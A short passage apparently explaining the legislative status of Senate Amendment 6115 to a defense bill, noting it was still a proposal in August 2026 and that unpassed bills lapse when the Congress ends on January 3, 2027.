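Senate Amendment 6115 has the quickest route into law, but the Senate must first adopt it and negotiators from both chambers must keep it in the final defense bill. It was still a proposal in August 2026. Employees should not rely on it until the president signs an act that contains its wording.

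The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The researcher's report is dated January 5.
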